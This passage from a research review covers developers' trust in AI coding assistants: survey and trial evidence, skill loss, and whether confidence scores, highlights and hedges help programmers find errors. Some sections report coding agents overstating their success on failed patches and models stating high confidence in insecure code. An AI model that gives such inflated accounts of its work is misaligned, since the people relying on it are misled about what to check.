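Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" barely changed, going from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale. But 40% of the students whose trust rose after the lecture reported a fall after the project. Students most often attributed rises in trust to correct code, and falls to incorrect code and the need for a competent programmer to do what Copilot could not.

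Students' belief that they knew what Copilot would do next changed the most, rising from 2.59 to 3.83. Shah and colleagues did not measure reliance or test whether the students could actually predict Copilot's behaviour. The instructor had deliberately demonstrated some of Copilot's errors, so students who learn about the tool on their own may react differently.

Professionals also diverged in how cautious they were over a longer period. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* reports questionnaires from 158 engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, including 95 who answered both. Frequency of use hardly changed, with 57% using an assistant daily in the first round and 61% in the second. But one participant said they had been much more cautious six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

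The engineers' worries changed too, with the share whose main concern was maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) rising from 3% to 19%. Maintainability problems take months to appear, so these engineers may have learned something from experience that they could not have learned in a short trial. However, 82% of those who answered both questionnaires had changed their combination of tools, so some of the shift may reflect new products rather than lessons from old ones. The questionnaires also recorded only perceptions, not what the engineers checked.

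More years of experience don't seem to guarantee better-targeted trust either. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched them do a security-relevant task with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent. None of the developers included security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, which Lee and See would call poor specificity.

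Bappy and colleagues grouped participants by whether they started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools, and the group did not reliably predict how securely they worked. With 15 people in three groups, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes, so the study compares people with different histories and does not show how anyone changed over time. Still, a programmer who knows that invoice data is sensitive can't assume that their prompts will reflect this.

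### What the 2026 trust survey measured

Most developers now say they trust AI output under some condition. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), run by the question-and-answer site for programmers, received 14,304 answers to a question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
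| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the two surveys asked different questions. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much people trusted the *accuracy* of AI output, with answers ranging from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A developer who somewhat distrusted the accuracy in 2025, and so checked everything, could truthfully have chosen the first answer in the table a year later and been counted in the increase without having changed their mind.

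The 31% is also doubtful. In 2025, 3.1% of respondents highly trusted AI's accuracy and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, which makes 32.7%. Another 45.7% distrusted it. The remaining 21.6% presumably chose the neutral option that Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) mentions. Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

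The people answering may have changed as well. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's channels, and that the 2026 edition dropped the question previously used to identify professional developers. Trust may well have risen, since assistants improved a great deal over the year, but these surveys can't show by how much.

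The most popular survey answer, trusting output that is easy to verify, is a sensible policy if people follow it. It requires little trust because programmers can check the output themselves. But it doesn't cover what they do when verification is hard, as with an explanation of an intermittent crash, and the survey had no question about how often they verify the easy cases.

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 26,000 users of JetBrains programming software, in which people with AI assistance ran their code less often per hour. They may have tested less, but they may also have spent more of each hour reading and prompting, or had an agent run the tests for them.

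### Why experience may leave trust uncorrected

A programmer learns from an error only after somebody finds it. Suppose an assistant's claims are accurate with probability *a*, and the programmer catches a share *c* of the false ones and takes all the rest to be true. Then

apparent accuracy = 1 − *c*(1 − *a*).

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the programmer's impression depends heavily on how many errors they catch:

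| Share of errors caught | Apparent accuracy | Errors missed in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 20 |
| 50% | 95% | 50 |
| 20% | 98% | 80 |

More experience makes this worse because it increases the programmer's confidence without making the estimate more accurate. After 1,000 claims, the programmer in the bottom row has seen 20 errors and 980 apparent successes, which seem to justify confidence in the 98%. The updating rule for trust therefore counts only verified claims as successes.

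The mistaken estimate can then reduce checking further. Suppose a six-minute check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes two hours. At the true error rate of 10%, the check saves 9.6 minutes of later work on average, more than it takes. At the apparent rate of 2%, it seems to save less than two minutes, so the programmer stops checking, catches fewer errors and becomes even more confident in the assistant. Errors that surface later can break this cycle, but only if someone traces them back to the assistant.

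People can also be wrong about whether an assistant helps at all. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had cut their time by 20%.

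METR (2026) did not find the slowdown again in a follow-up that began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

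Developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not tell by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and found that AI cut completion time by about 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Participants in the Bard study made the same misjudgment as those in METR's first trial. They took longer when they used Bard but felt more efficient. Qian and Wexler suggest that using Bard took less mental effort, which people may have mistaken for speed. If so, programmers feel that an assistant has helped a lot partly because the work felt easier, and they may keep feeling that way despite many errors.

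### Losing the ability to check

The share of errors a programmer catches depends on skill, and relying on AI may slow the growth of that skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested this. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and then took a quiz. Only some of them had an AI assistant for the tasks.

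The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, the gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to notice that an assistant's code is wrong and work out why. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance.

InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as those without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the first group may already have been keener to learn.

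A quiz taken right after one session can't show what happens over months. The engineers were also learning something new, and an expert reviewing familiar code may lose nothing. But a programmer who learns every new library this way could end up responsible for more and more code whose errors they would struggle to catch.

Finished work won't necessarily show whether a programmer relies too much on the assistant. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output while differing in the skill they have acquired. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI-assisted practice such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer rapid debugging retries. A programmer who was simply getting better might show similar signs. To tell the difference,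 programmers have to try something without the assistant.

### Three ways of giving up on an assistant

Users can also drift the other way, toward abandonment, which can mean rejecting a single suggestion, no longer using the assistant for one kind of task, or giving up the tool altogether. Surveys and commentary often group these together, although their consequences and the evidence on them differ a good deal.

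Rejection of single suggestions is the best-documented kind of rejection, because software records it. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could count the suggestions from AI reviewers that developers had adopted. Wrongly rejecting one suggestion usually does little harm, and the programmer can judge again when the next one appears.

Evidence on whether developers stop using AI for whole kinds of task comes mostly from surveys. Stack Overflow reported in 2025 that 76% of developers did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but that percentage includes only people who had ruled out AI for at least one task. Among everyone who answered, the published response counts give about 65% for deployment and monitoring, 59% for project planning and 24% for writing code. These are plans, and many respondents had probably never tried AI for deployment, so the figures don't show how many gave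 up after a bad experience.

The Bard study offers a little behavioural evidence. On questions that the documentation could answer, experts were more likely than novices to skip Bard, and skipping it was associated with higher scores. On open-ended questions, experts and novices did not clearly differ in how often they skipped it. The experts seem to have matched their reliance to the kind of question, which is good judgment rather than aversion. However, their scepticism also had a drawback, since they were less likely to use Bard to correct a wrong answer. There seems to be no comparable record of programmers dropping an assistant for one kind of work over months.

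The only evidence on abandonment comes from questionnaires, which are badly suited to detecting it. In the six-month study of professionals, only 4 of the 105 people who completed the second questionnaire were not using an assistant, and some of those 4 may never have started. But 40% of the original group did not complete the second questionnaire, and people who had given up on AI had less reason to answer a survey about it.

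Many participants had changed products, but this often meant adding one, since the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. METR's follow-up suggests that few of its developers abandoned AI entirely. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

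Dropping an assistant for one kind of task may be the form of abandonment to watch for. It is often the right decision, but it also means the programmer gets no new evidence that could reverse it. A programmer who stopped asking for database changes after two bad ones will still have only those two failures to judge by after three model updates.

### Signs of drift and what to record

Drift is hard to notice from the inside because each decision looks much like the one before. Most signs of it also have an innocent explanation, so it helps to record something that can tell the two apart:

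| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Towards over-trust** | | |
| Colleagues or users find more of the errors in accepted code | The tasks have become harder | Who found each error, and when |
| The programmer runs fewer tests per change | An agent or automated build runs them | Which tests ran, and what started them |
| Payment code gets the same glance as a throwaway script | Good tests already cover the payment code | The check used and the harm an error could do |
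| **Towards abandonment** | | |
| The programmer dismisses suggestions unread | Most of them concern trivial matters | Test results for a random few of those dismissed |
| The programmer rewrites code that passed its tests | The tests miss important cases | The fault that the rewrite fixed, if any |
| A kind of task never goes to the assistant | The current model has failed at it | Date, model version and result of the last attempt |

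No study appears to have tested a log like this, but it would supply feedback that ordinary use lacks. One line per error lets programmers estimate the share they catch. If they caught 9 errors before merging and 6 more turned up later, they caught at most 60%, since some errors are probably still hidden. If the next quarter's figures are 4 and 8, the share has fallen to at most 33%. With numbers this small the fall could be chance, but it is a good reason to look at how they missed those 8 errors before merging.

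The error log omits errors nobody found, so it can't be used to calculate the assistant's true error rate. Estimating that rate requires thoroughly checking a random sample of claims. An assistant with a steady error rate of 10% produces four or more false claims in a sample of 20 about 13% of the time, so pooling several months of results is better than reacting to one month.

Programmers can track their own debugging skill by writing down what they think is causing a bug before they read the assistant's diagnosis, and later marking which was right. This takes about a minute. If their guesses get worse over several months on code they work with regularly, they should debug more of it themselves.

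Programmers need a comparison to find out whether the assistant saves time, because impressions are unreliable. A programmer can list 20 tasks of similar size, toss a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, and time them all. Settling the list before the first toss helps keep them from leaving out the tasks they most want help with, as METR's developers did. Twenty tasks will reveal only a large difference, but METR's first trial found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the saving developers perceived and the measured effect.

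Types of task that the programmer has stopped delegating are worth trying again after each major model update, starting with low-risk examples and full checks. Three good results are encouraging but not enough to relax the checks, since an assistant that still fails 30% of the time will get three in a row right about a third of the time.

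## Choosing signals that show uncertainty

Showing programmers how confident a model is doesn't reliably help them find its errors. In the main experiment on highlighting, marking code to which a model had assigned a low probability worked no better than marking nothing. Marking code that other programmers had needed to change did help, but tool-makers rarely have data that good. Models' stated confidence also tends to be too high, and people follow confidence labels even when the labels are wrong.

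### Sources of confidence

A language model writes code one token at a time, and computes a probability for every token it could write next. A tool can use the probability of each chosen token as a confidence signal. To score a whole suggestion of *k* tokens, it can take the geometric mean:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

This average can hide a token with a low probability. Suppose a line of code has 20 tokens. Nineteen have a probability of 99%, and one, the name of an option, has a probability of 30%. The line scores 93%, although the model had only a 25% chance of writing exactly that line. The programmer would learn more from seeing the option marked than from seeing the score.

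An edit model instead predicts how likely a programmer is to change or delete each token. It needs records of what people did with earlier suggestions. A company that runs a popular assistant may have these records, but a small team probably won't.

Agreement between samples is a third signal of uncertainty. If four of five fresh sessions give the same diagnosis of a crash, the agreement is 80%. Running five sessions takes five times as much compute as asking once, and a mistake the model makes consistently will still get a score near 100%. Comparing samples of code is also harder than comparing diagnoses, because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

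The assistant can also state its confidence as a percentage or in phrases such as "I think". This works with any model, but the estimate is also generated text and may be as wrong as the claim it describes.

### Why a probable token can belong to a false claim

A token's probability measures how likely the model was to write it in that context, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. After the words "All tests", "pass" is a likely next word whether or not anyone ran the tests. In the invoice function, a setting for three retries is probable because code that handles network failures often has one. The code that should use the setting is missing, so it has no tokens and therefore no probability.

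A model can also assign a high probability to a common mistake. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept suggesting SHA-256 for storing passwords, without a salt (random data added to each password). This is common in public code, but an attacker can quickly test guesses against the resulting hashes.

A low token probability often means only that the model had several good options. If "total", "amount" and "balance" are equally suitable names for a variable, none can have a probability above 33%, so a tool that marks improbable tokens may mark whichever one the model picks.

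### Highlighting improbable tokens and likely edits

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlight on 30 programmers at a large US technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three short Python programs written by Codex, the model behind early versions of Copilot. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on improbable tokens, and one had highlights on tokens that an edit model predicted people would change. The researchers randomised which program had which highlights and let everyone run a set of tests.

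To build the edit model, the researchers had nine other people correct the same programs, with six people correcting each one. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the cut-off for improbable tokens so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total, so the amount of highlighting was unlikely to explain any difference between the two.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
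|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per program | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed or removed | n/a | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no detectable benefit over no highlighting on any measure. Programmers were about 10% faster with highlights on tokens likely to be edited than with highlights on improbable tokens (p = 0.003). The speed gain over no highlighting was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. Programmers also added fewer characters with highlights on likely edits than with no highlights, which suggests less rewriting.

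The highlights on likely edits also changed what people edited. Without highlights, programmers changed 47% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, and with highlights they changed 65%. For improbable tokens, the share rose only from 23% to 26%, so colour alone was not enough to make people edit a token. One participant saw so many highlights on improbable tokens that they ignored them all as noise.

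This was close to a best case for the edit model, because it was based on people's earlier corrections to the same three programs. A product would have to predict edits to code nobody had seen, so its highlights would be less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that accurate highlights can help, but it doesn't show that a tool-maker can produce them.

Even these highlights could not mark missing code. One program, which converted numbers to base 7, passed all the tests once a programmer deleted a highlighted zero, but still mishandled one case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who had highlights on likely edits submitted it with this bug, as did three of ten with highlights on improbable tokens and two of eleven with none. The three with highlights on likely edits submitted soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. These groups are too small to show that the highlights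 made people careless, but some participants said they took unmarked code to be correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," one said.

### A follow-up with explained alternatives

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current assistant. Codex made some crude errors that current assistants would rarely make, such as ending blocks of Python with a keyword from another language. More than half of the participants had never used AI code completion. Programmers who are used to it might respond differently to highlights on subtler errors.

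The closest follow-up is the HiLDe experiment, which changed both the highlights and what programmers could do with them. HiLDe is a completion tool that starts from the model's uncertainty about each token and gives more weight to tokens whose alternatives would change how the program behaves. A second model rates how much each alternative matters, so a choice between two ways of storing passwords gets much more weight than a choice between two variable names. Programmers can click on a highlight to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation.

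Eighteen participants, 16 of them students, each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. The researchers chose tasks that tended to make the model write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. Code written with HiLDe had 2.67 vulnerabilities on average, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. Participants deliberately fixed 42 security problems, 71% of them while using HiLDe.

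They also spent longer considering a completion before accepting it, 76 seconds compared with 36. The experiment can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the alternatives and explanations, and the explanations may account for most of the combined effect. Many participants said that without explanations they struggled to choose between the ordinary assistant's suggestions.

When the ordinary assistant's alternatives all used the same method, five participants took the repetition as a sign that the method was correct. One called it "the only true way to do this". Tools that show agreement between samples as a confidence score could encourage the same mistake.

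A list of alternatives can also leave out the right one. In a task that involved restricting file access to one folder, participants often chose a HiLDe alternative that blocked one kind of attack but left the code open to another. The only participant to block both used the ordinary assistant, after reading the documentation.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

The usual measure of model calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right. Then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

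ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in group *b* and *N* is the total. Zero is perfect. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Suggestions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.12, all of it from overconfidence in the larger group.

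Platt scaling is a common correction. It turns the original score *s* into a new probability with a logistic curve:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).

A tool-maker chooses *a* and *b* to fit a set of outputs already known to be right or wrong. For these 100 suggestions, *a* is about 2.31 and *b* about −0.98. A score of 90% then becomes 75%, a score of 60% stays at 60%, and the ECE falls to zero. The ECE would probably be a little higher on new suggestions.

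Platt scaling makes the confidence scores match the assistant's actual accuracy, but it doesn't make errors easier to find, because it never changes the ranking of suggestions as long as *a* is positive. Of the assistant's 28 wrong suggestions, 20 are still in the higher-confidence group, so a programmer who checked only the lower-confidence group would catch at most 8.

A different measure, AUROC, shows how well a score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. For the 100 suggestions, AUROC is 0.56 both before and after Platt scaling.

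The signal with the better ECE can have the worse AUROC. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether an agent built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has succeeded. On Python tasks, calibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.021 but an AUROC of only 0.555. A method that reads the model's internal representations had a slightly worse ECE, 0.028, and a much better AUROC, 0.711. The second signal would be far more useful for deciding what to check, but a tool-maker needs access to the model's internals to build it.

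### Platt scaling in code editors

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested Platt scaling on 24.8 million interactions with code completions in Java, Python and Kotlin, collected from about 760,000 devices between January and July 2025. Mellum, a small completion model made by JetBrains, generated the suggestions, and developers accepted 26% of them.

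The researchers first fitted one general correction for Mellum's confidence to about 20,000 examples, based on how closely its code matched the code that belonged in the gap. They then tested whether the corrected confidence predicted what developers accepted, and concluded that the correction did not, on average, make confidence more reliable.

The correction improved the ECE from 0.301 to 0.092. But the researchers also used the Brier skill score to compare the predictions with a trivial rule that gives every suggestion the average acceptance rate. A score of zero means the predictions are no better than the rule, and one means they are perfect. The correction raised the score from −0.558 to −0.015, so a tool that displayed the average, 26%, beside every suggestion would have done about as well.

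Separate corrections for each language did not consistently help. Corrections that adapted to each developer reduced squared error by about 2% compared with the trivial rule (a skill score of 0.020). Adapting to each of a developer's projects made predictions worse where there was little data.

Scoring smaller pieces of output may work better for some tasks. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports lower calibration error with fine-grained scores than with a single score for the whole output, on tasks such as repairing bugs and responding to review comments. This makes sense for a repair, where one wrong condition can ruin an otherwise correct change, but lower calibration error doesn't guarantee that the scores help people find the wrong condition.

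### Why acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness

A correction fitted to acceptance treats wrong code as a success whenever programmers accept it. Tool-makers are tempted to use acceptance because their software already records it. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions with similar raw scores, and 60 are right. Programmers accept 57 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones. Platt scaling fitted to acceptance would display 90% confidence, although only 60% of the suggestions are right. It would appear perfectly calibrated when checked against acceptance, because programmers accepted 90 of the 100 suggestions.

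The display could then make the problem worse. If programmers accept four more wrong suggestions in every hundred because they saw "90%", the next round of fitting will raise the figure to 94%. The assistant would appear to have improved, although only the programmers' behaviour had changed.

Programmers miss enough errors for uncertainty signals to matter. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment.

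Developers' acceptance of suggestions is a particularly poor signal of correctness for security code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution either way, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure, even though they knew the researchers would assess its security. A confidence score fitted to what these developers kept would have rated insecure code highly.

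A low acceptance rate can also make a model look worse than it is. A developer may dismiss a correct completion because they had a different approach in mind, so Mellum's 26% acceptance rate doesn't mean that 74% of its suggestions were wrong.

Edit models have the same weakness, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody notices a type of error, nobody edits it, and the model learns to leave it unmarked. Tool-makers can avoid this by fitting confidence to a random sample of outputs that someone has checked thoroughly, including outputs that programmers accepted. A few hundred such checks may be more useful than millions of acceptances, because programmers keep missing the same types of error when they accept code.

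### High confidence in failed patches and insecure code

Coding agents overestimate their own success on hard tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks that required changes to several files in real projects. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the proposed change and estimated the chance that it was correct. This agent could explore the code but not see test results.

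| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were too high, and they barely differed between successes and failures. Newer models have replaced all three. If the newer models solve more of these tasks, their estimates could come closer to their actual success rate without getting any better at identifying the failures.

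Seeing a plausible solution may itself raise confidence. In a task about a web browser's dark mode, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, a setting whose exact name it could not look up. A reviewing agent that had read the proposed change estimated 82%, but the change failed. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though each difference could have been due to chance.

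Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this too could have been chance. For GPT, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally for good and bad changes, and Platt scaling alone would have cut the ECE to 0.01. The bug-finding reviews cost 52 cents each, compared with 23 cents for the correctness reviews.

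Agreement between models was no better as a signal. When the researchers asked for estimates before the attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Stated confidence is sometimes useful for ranking outputs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' confidence was consistently too high but still helped sort likely successes from likely failures. This seems to depend on the task and the model, so tool-makers need to test it on the kind of work their users do.

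The evidence on insecure code is similar, although it comes partly from older and smaller models. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 short Python programs for tasks that invite security mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrote secure code about 14% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 17% and Qwen3-Coder-Next 6%. For GPT-4o-mini, 34% of programs were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 18% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen.

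Another analysis in the same paper gives lower figures, 17% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% to 10% for the others. Even with these figures, more than half of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs must have been insecure, because only 14% of all its programs were secure. A team that skipped security review whenever confidence was above 80% would let most of those programs through.

Some of the models' apparent overconfidence about security was a failure to anticipate ordinary bugs, because the researchers counted code that did not work as insecure but had told the models to assume that it worked when estimating its security. Token probabilities were even less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.80, because the models assigned similarly high probabilities to insecure and secure code.

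Confidence was an even poorer guide when the models had to fix vulnerabilities in existing projects. The share of outputs that were both insecure and highly confident rose to 70–83%. Siddiq and colleagues also counted patches that did not build as insecure, and they attribute roughly half to four fifths of the rise in calibration error, depending on the model, to those patches. Building the code would expose these failures at once, so confident patches that build but are still vulnerable are more worrying.

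Agreement between samples appears almost perfectly calibrated in this study, with an ECE close to zero, only because the researchers calculated "agreement" as the share of 20 samples that passed the security tests. The score therefore used the same test results it was meant to predict, and a programmer who has those results doesn't need it.

### How people follow wrong confidence labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence labels affect people's decisions. The 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answers. The advice supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted it to be right half the time.

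In eight puzzles, the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. In seven the labels were reversed, and the other five had medium confidence. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it did not.

Misleading confidence labels led people both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice. The researchers' index of automation bias compares how often people given wrong advice abandoned a right answer with how often they kept it, and it rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Their index of conservatism bias compares how often people given right advice kept a wrong answer with how often they corrected it. This index rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so showing low confidence in good advice did more harm than showing high confidence in bad advice.

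Since everyone saw both kinds of label, the high and low labels were right only 8 times in 15, barely better than chance. Participants followed them anyway, and had little chance to discover the problem because the first three puzzles contained no wrong advice or misleading labels. A programmer who tries a new tool on easy tasks may similarly form too favorable an impression of its confidence scores.

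The puzzles always came in the same order, and the matching and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result. The participants were members of the public, and they could not test the advice the way a programmer can test code by running it. Still, a tool-maker can't count on users to notice that a label is unreliable and start ignoring it.

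### Numbers, highlights, hedges and warnings

A well-founded confidence estimate can still fail because of how a tool presents it.

| Format | Evidence from programmers | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Interviews, mostly unfavourable | High confidence in a false claim; no clear next step |
| Highlight | Two small experiments | Too many marks; errors in unmarked or missing code |
| Verbal hedge | No direct test found | Hedging everything; firm wording for a false claim |
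| General warning | One experiment on password storage | Habituation; no sign of which claim is wrong |

**Numbers** are precise, but programmers say they don't know what to do with them. Almost all participants in the highlighting experiment disliked seeing exact probabilities, and one said that 80% and 90% felt about the same. A score for a whole function also doesn't show which part to check. Numbers are more useful to the software behind the interface. For example, it could send every change with a score below 70% for extra review. That only works if changes with low scores contain more errors, and a confident false claim would still get through.

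Koohestani and colleagues recommend showing uncertainty with colours instead of numbers, based on design sessions, interviews with five developers and a survey of 153. The survey offers limited support for this because both of the designs it compared used colour. About half of respondents preferred coloured lines in a panel of generated code, 37% preferred a coloured signal beside completions, and 11.5% rejected both. Each design received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. Respondents were reacting to pictures of the designs, and nobody tested whether the colours helped developers find errors.

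**Highlights** show where to look, but they can mark too much because most lines are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lines contain a fault, and a tool highlights 80% of the faulty lines and 10% of the sound ones. It marks 114 lines, and only 16 of them, or one in seven, are faulty. A stricter setting might mark 50% of the faulty lines and 2% of the sound ones. About a third of the roughly 30 marked lines would then be faulty, but ten faulty lines would be unmarked.

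The first setting might suit a payment system and the second a prototype. Developers in both studies asked to control the threshold themselves. A highlight should also come with an explanation or a suggested next step. In the first experiment, people complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete a token, add something or rewrite the line. HiLDe's alternatives were meant to address this problem.

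**Verbal hedges** suit explanations and diagnoses, which have no lines of code to mark. "The payment service may be dropping connections, but I haven't seen its logs" is more useful than "I'm 70% sure" because it tells the programmer what to check. The best evidence for verbal hedges comes from outside programming. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that matched the model's internal confidence improved readers' calibration. Anaya González and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which uncertainty expressed in ordinary language reduced over-reliance on a model's answers.

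A hedge is informative only if the assistant uses it selectively. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the assistant hedges 8 of the true claims and 12 of the 20 false ones. A hedged claim then has a 60% chance of being false, while a firm one has a 10% chance. If the assistant instead hedges 72 of the true claims and 19 of the false ones, a hedged claim has a 21% chance of being false, which is close to the 20% rate for all claims. Programmers would be right to ignore hedges like these. Selective hedging also has a risk, because the 8 unhedged false claims in the first example may seem safer than they would if the assistant never hedged.

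**General warnings**, such as a line under the chat box saying the assistant can make mistakes, appear beside true and false claims alike. They may lower a newcomer's expectations, but they can't help anyone choose which claim to check. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* reports that researchers who had found many errors in ChatGPT's answers considered its generic warning insufficient. They recommended that each answer show how uncertain it is, but had not tested whether this would work.

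The most relevant test with programmers is *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), in which 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords, some with a manipulated version of ChatGPT that gave insecure advice. The researchers tried warnings about insecure suggestions, prompts to consider security, and published guidelines on storing passwords. According to a summary by Bappy and colleagues, the prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. They mention no such benefit from the warnings.

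The wording of the task also seems to matter. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, found that explicit security instructions steered developers who used AI assistants towards secure solutions, while the tools alone did not. A tool can display a specific reminder, such as "Check that this password function uses a salt", whenever code handles passwords. Because the reminder appears whether or not the code is wrong, it isn't a confidence signal, and the tool doesn't have to estimate how likely an error is.

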